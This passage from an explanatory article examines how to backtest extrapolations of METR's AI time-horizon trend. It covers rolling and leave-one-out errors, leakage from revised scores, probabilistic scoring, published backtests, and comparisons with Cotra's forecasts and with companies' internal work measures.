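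The table applies this test to the six-model example, starting with a fit to three models. It adds Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, as a seventh model. Each error is log₂(measured / predicted), so +1 means the measured horizon was twice the forecast.

| Newest model in the fit | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.98 | +1.11 | +1.02 | +1.74 |
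| o3 | – | +0.51 | +0.33 | +0.99 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | +0.08 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | – | +0.69 |

All ten forecasts were too low. Residuals could not have revealed this, because they always average zero.

The ten errors contain much less information than ten independent forecasts would. Errors in the same column share a measurement, so if METR overestimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by half a doubling, all four errors in the last column are half a doubling too high. Errors in the same row share a fitted line. A single speed-up in early 2025 could have made every forecast in the table too low.

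Longer forecasts leave even fewer tests. The series runs from March 2023 to February 2026, so fitting the line to the first year leaves room for one complete year-ahead forecast and most of a second. The series is too short to test a four-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 hindcasts of technology costs also overlapped, but they covered 53 technologies, so a break in one trend could not affect them all.

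Keeping only record-setting models biases the errors upward. A model with a horizon below Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would not have entered the series, so the error for the last forecast, which was 447 minutes, could not have been lower than −0.48. Forecasting the longest horizon measured as of a given date is fairer, because a year without progress then counts as a miss.

### Leave-one-out tests mostly check interpolation

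A leave-one-out test predicts each model from all the others, including later ones, so for recent models its errors are closer to residuals than to forecast errors:

| Model predicted | Residual | Leave-one-out error | Forecast from earlier models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.27 | +0.34 | +0.98 |
| GPT-5 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

When the test leaves out o3, the fit still includes the later results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which keep the right-hand end of the line high. A forecaster in April 2025 had neither result. The last two columns agree only for Claude Opus 4.5 because it is the newest model, so leaving it out leaves no later results in the fit.

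The example's overall leave-one-out error of 1.05 doublings is also misleading because more than 60% of the squared error comes from GPT-4 0314, the oldest model. The test predicts that model's result by extending a line backward from later models.

Some tests hold out tasks instead of AI models, as METR (2026) did when comparing success curves. These tests can't check the trend, because the fit already includes each AI model's results on most of the tasks.

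### Revised scores leak later knowledge

A fair test uses only the data that existed on the forecast date. Most forecasts in the rolling test break this rule. METR published the horizons in the six-model example on January 29, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster could have used them to predict that model's horizon, but not the horizons of earlier models.

METR's older task suite, TH1, gives a better idea of what earlier forecasters would have seen. The next table compares how well each suite's measurements of earlier models predict its measurement of the model that follows.

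| Model predicted | Error with revised horizons (TH1.1) | Error with older horizons (TH1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.98 | +0.60 |
| GPT-5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.60 |

With the revised horizons, the line predicts 303 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the measured 320. With the older horizons, it predicts 190 minutes, against a measured 289. The revision made the line through the earlier models steeper. For o3 and GPT-5, though, the older horizons gave smaller errors. In either case, a test on revised scores evaluates a forecast that nobody could have made at the time, because the revised scores weren't yet available.

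A test should also account for publication delays. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart 25 days after the model's release, so a test with a forecast date within those 25 days should exclude that model's result.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that answer forecasting questions. The agents answer each question as of a past date, when the answer was still unknown, and can search an archive and the live web for material published before then. An analyst testing a trend line has a harder problem, because restricting the data doesn't remove what the analyst already knows. Someone who now decides to fit only models released since 2023 knows how well that window would have worked.

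### Scores for a single forecast

Multiplying a forecast's error in doublings by its doubling time gives the error in time. The six-model line predicted 7.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 0.69 doublings too low. At 137 days per doubling, the model arrived about 94 days earlier than the line implied.

Measuring a forecast's error in doublings can give a different impression from measuring it in calendar time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. But less than six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark.

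A forecaster who gives ranges can also check coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. About 95% of results should fall inside 95% intervals, but four tests are too few to measure this well. Intervals that contain only 60% of results would still contain all four about 13% of the time.

A forecast can also score well on coverage by giving a range too wide to be useful. When the fit uses only three models, the standard 95% prediction interval for o3 contains the result, but it runs from about five milliseconds to about 80 years of round-the-clock work, a factor of about 700,000 in each direction from the central forecast.

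A proper score discourages this, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. One such score is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here x is a possible value of the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, and y is the actual result. 1[x ≥ y] is 0 when x is below the result and 1 otherwise. The score measures how far the forecast's cumulative probability is from that step. It is in doublings, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single value, the score equals the absolute error.

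The next table scores three forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6. All are bell curves on the logarithmic scale, centered on 7.4 hours.

| 95% range | CRPS (doublings) |
|---|---|
| 5.7 to 9.8 hours | 0.57 |
| 2.5 to 22 hours | 0.41 |
| 8 minutes to 440 hours | 0.76 |

The middle forecast, which uses the standard error of a new observation in the six-model example, scores best. The narrow forecast is too confident, and the wide one gives too little probability to values near the result.

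Any score needs a rival for comparison. A simple one is the latest measured value plus average past growth, which is the random walk's central forecast:

| Model predicted | Trend line (minutes) | Last value plus drift (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61 | 74 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 151 | 204 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 303 | 357 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 447 | 447 | 719 |

The root mean squared error is 0.65 doublings for the trend line and 0.50 for the simpler method. With four results, that difference could easily be luck, but there is no evidence here that fitting a line forecasts better than the simpler method.

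### Published backtests

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a rolling test on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting their forecasting methods to all the earlier groups. They scored only the predictions for frontier models.

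They compared six methods. Two predicted benchmark scores directly, from the release date or from the computation used in training. The other four first predicted one of two general measures of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. One was the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. The other was an Elo rating, calculated from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

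| Intermediate measure | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

A close fit did not guarantee a good forecast. The lines predicting the two general measures from release date or computation all had an R² above 0.91, but the method that used computation to predict Elo ratings had more than twice the error of the best method.

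To limit leaks, Pimpale and colleagues calculated the principal component for each forecast only from data up to that point, and they left out the benchmark they were predicting. Elo ratings are harder to protect because a rating depends on which other models are in the pool. A rating taken from a later leaderboard can therefore reflect later results.

The paper's title refers to agents, but all six benchmarks in this test consist of questions or written instructions. The researchers used the results to choose a method, then applied it to agent benchmarks without backtesting it on them. Some test windows were only two months long, and the researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

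Their agent forecasts had intervals of very different widths. They expected the best systems to solve 90% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected agents to match an expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so the actual date could easily fall within it.

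Some evidence suggests that the central RE-Bench date was too late. METR's task suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, with a pass mark based on what people achieve in about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed at least 86% of its attempts on each of the four tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not mastered. This pass mark differs from the paper's expert baseline, so these results don't settle whether the forecast was too late.

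An earlier paper, Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), found a similar benefit from combining many measures. It extrapolated scores on a large collection of language tasks to models trained with ten times as much computation. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score and 18 for individual tasks. A time horizon also combines many tasks, but near the top of the suite it depends on only a few.

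For longer forecasts, the evidence comes from other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas on cost data for 62 technologies, using only the data available at each past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law, which links costs to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law, generalized to mean exponential improvement over time. This supports exponential extrapolation as a starting point, but costs have a fixed unit, whereas AI time horizons depend on a changing task suite.

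The closest 2026 counterpart for AI is Epoch AI's comparison of eight curve shapes, which favored separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

### METR's March 2025 trend against later models

METR's first published trend, a doubling every seven months, can be tested against more than a year and a half of later results. The test needs a starting point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fair choice because it held the record in the six-model example when METR published the trend. Its horizon is 56 minutes on TH1 and 60 minutes on TH1.1. The table starts from 56 minutes for the TH1 result and from 60 minutes for the others.

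| Later result | Task suite | Seven-month trend | Measured | Error (doublings) | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | TH1 | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours | +1.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | TH1.1 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | +1.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | TH1.1 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | +2.0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | TH2 | 7.9 hours | About 40 hours | +2.3 | 16 |

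The trend was too slow by a growing margin. The last row uses the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, which isn't a precise measurement, and the date of METR's update, November 20. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so OpenAI must have released GPT-6 Astra before that date, so the true error is somewhat larger.

The change of task suite could instead have inflated the last error. If TH2 gives horizons twice as long as TH1.1 for the same model, correcting for that reduces the error to 1.3 doublings, which means the original trend would still have underpredicted the horizon by more than a factor of two.

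The error also depends on the starting point. Extending the trend from o3 instead gives 13 hours for November 2026, which reduces the error to 1.6 doublings. But OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so that calculation uses information that wasn't available for the March forecast.

Kwa and colleagues' faster estimate, a doubling every 143 days based on 2024 models, did better but was still too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it gives a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 hours for November 2026. These forecasts are too low by 1.2 and 0.9 doublings.

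### Forecasts from January 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at 12 hours. By that estimate, more than half of the 2.3 doublings needed to go from five hours to 24 had already happened.

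By March 5, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The METR suite then had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. If the January forecast was a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, it implied about a 1% chance of a time horizon that long.

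GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median and at least 1.3 doublings below the March guess, so the original forecast has been closer than the revision so far. But at METR's latest rate, the trend would reach about 50 hours by December 31, slightly above Cotra's January range. Cotra also doubted in March that METR could build enough long tasks to measure the true horizon.

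Simple extrapolations from the same period give a useful comparison. The forecasts below all start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on TH1.1, except the six-model line, which starts slightly lower.

| Growth assumption in January 2026 | Forecast for November 20, 2026 | Error against 40 hours (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 (196.5 days) | 19 hours | +1.1 |
| Last value plus drift, six models (151 days) | 28 hours | +0.5 |
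| Six-model trend line (137 days) | 32 hours | +0.3 |
| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) | 36 hours | +0.1 |
| Tenfold growth a year | 52 hours | −0.4 |
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days) | 90 hours | −1.2 |

The tenfold rate comes from *METR Time Horizons*. The middle-length windows did best, while the longest was too slow and the shortest too fast.

This ranking is fragile because it is uncertain how horizons on the two task suites compare. If TH2 doubles the horizons relative to TH1.1, the comparable result is 20 hours instead of 40, and the trend since 2019 becomes the best forecast.

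The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar problem. Measured against the 12-hour result, the six-model line has an error of +0.69 doublings, but METR's figure using only private tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly matches the line's prediction. Across METR's interval for the model, 5.3 to 66 hours, the error could be from −0.5 to +3.1 doublings.

The comparison also mixes horizons measured before METR corrected its code in March 2026 (those of the six models) with one measured after (the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6). The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so the comparable figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could be as high as 15 hours, which would raise the error to a full doubling.

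### How much one result can show

Results soon after a forecast barely distinguish between growth rates. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 considered doubling times of seven months and 89 days equally likely. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5, the forecaster would expect 6.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with the seven-month doubling time and 9.4 hours with the 89-day one. If single results have a standard error of 0.79 doublings, as in the six-model forecast, a measurement of 12 hours favors the faster rate by only about 1.6 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to about 61%.

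By November, the two rates' predictions were 2.4 doublings apart. A result from that far ahead can distinguish between the rates much better, but the forecaster has to wait most of a year for it and needs measurements that stay comparable over that time.

A near miss is weak evidence about whether a forecaster's ranges are well calibrated. One result in five should land above an 80th percentile, so a horizon slightly over 40 hours would be unremarkable for Cotra's forecast. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. Cotra's post is titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and METR's seven-month trend was also too low for every later model scored here. But these errors may share one cause, a faster growth rate since 2024, so they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

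People also tend to overreact to the latest model. In August 2025, after GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Commenters on tdo's post judged the *AI 2027* scenario more harshly. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best score was about 75%. Six months later, Cotra more than quadrupled a median forecast in response to Claude Opus 4.6. Neither model's result was enough to estimate the new growth rate confidently.

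### Benchmark horizons or work inside companies

All these scores use METR's measured horizon as the outcome. Naam (November 2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should instead look at how well AI does real work inside AI companies, and found that popular extrapolations were far too high on that measure.

Naam compared models' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons projected from Epoch AI's capability index were 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

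The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than the larger ones, which compare the projected frontier with each company's own results. The smaller ratios also roughly agree with METR's measurements. Earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about seven to ten hours, or 33 to 50 times 12 minutes.

Naam's internal figures come from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. Besides task success, OpenAI's document covers topics such as agent use, how researchers spend their time, code changes and the number of experiments. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but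 failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

These figures make the gap much smaller at 50% success. If agents complete nearly half of two- to four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours or somewhat more, so METR's 40 hours is roughly 10 to 20 times as long, instead of 33 times or more. The internal horizon also depends heavily on which tasks a company includes, because results vary between types of work.

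An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam discusses. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as written, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve with a β of 0.86, as in the earlier example, the measured 80% horizon would be one-fifth as long, even though the agent's ability is unchanged.

Still, impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its capability index.

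Benchmark horizons can also understate what AI can do on some projects. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which are precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. In March 2026, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work. Cotra also argues that long projects are easier to divide into parts, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. A forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon could therefore be right for METR's tasks but too late for some projects and too early for others.

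A constant gap matters less to a doubling-time forecast than a growing one. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach each threshold about 18 months later. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That would challenge the use of METR's growth rate for in-company work, though four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate any better than a short series of time horizons can.

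Extrapolations could also be tested against how much time AI saves researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Repeating the test with each new model would give a series that doesn't depend on estimates of task length, but this pilot covered only one task and one pair of models.

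Outsiders can't yet score forecasts of research acceleration for at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the researchers who saw that evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
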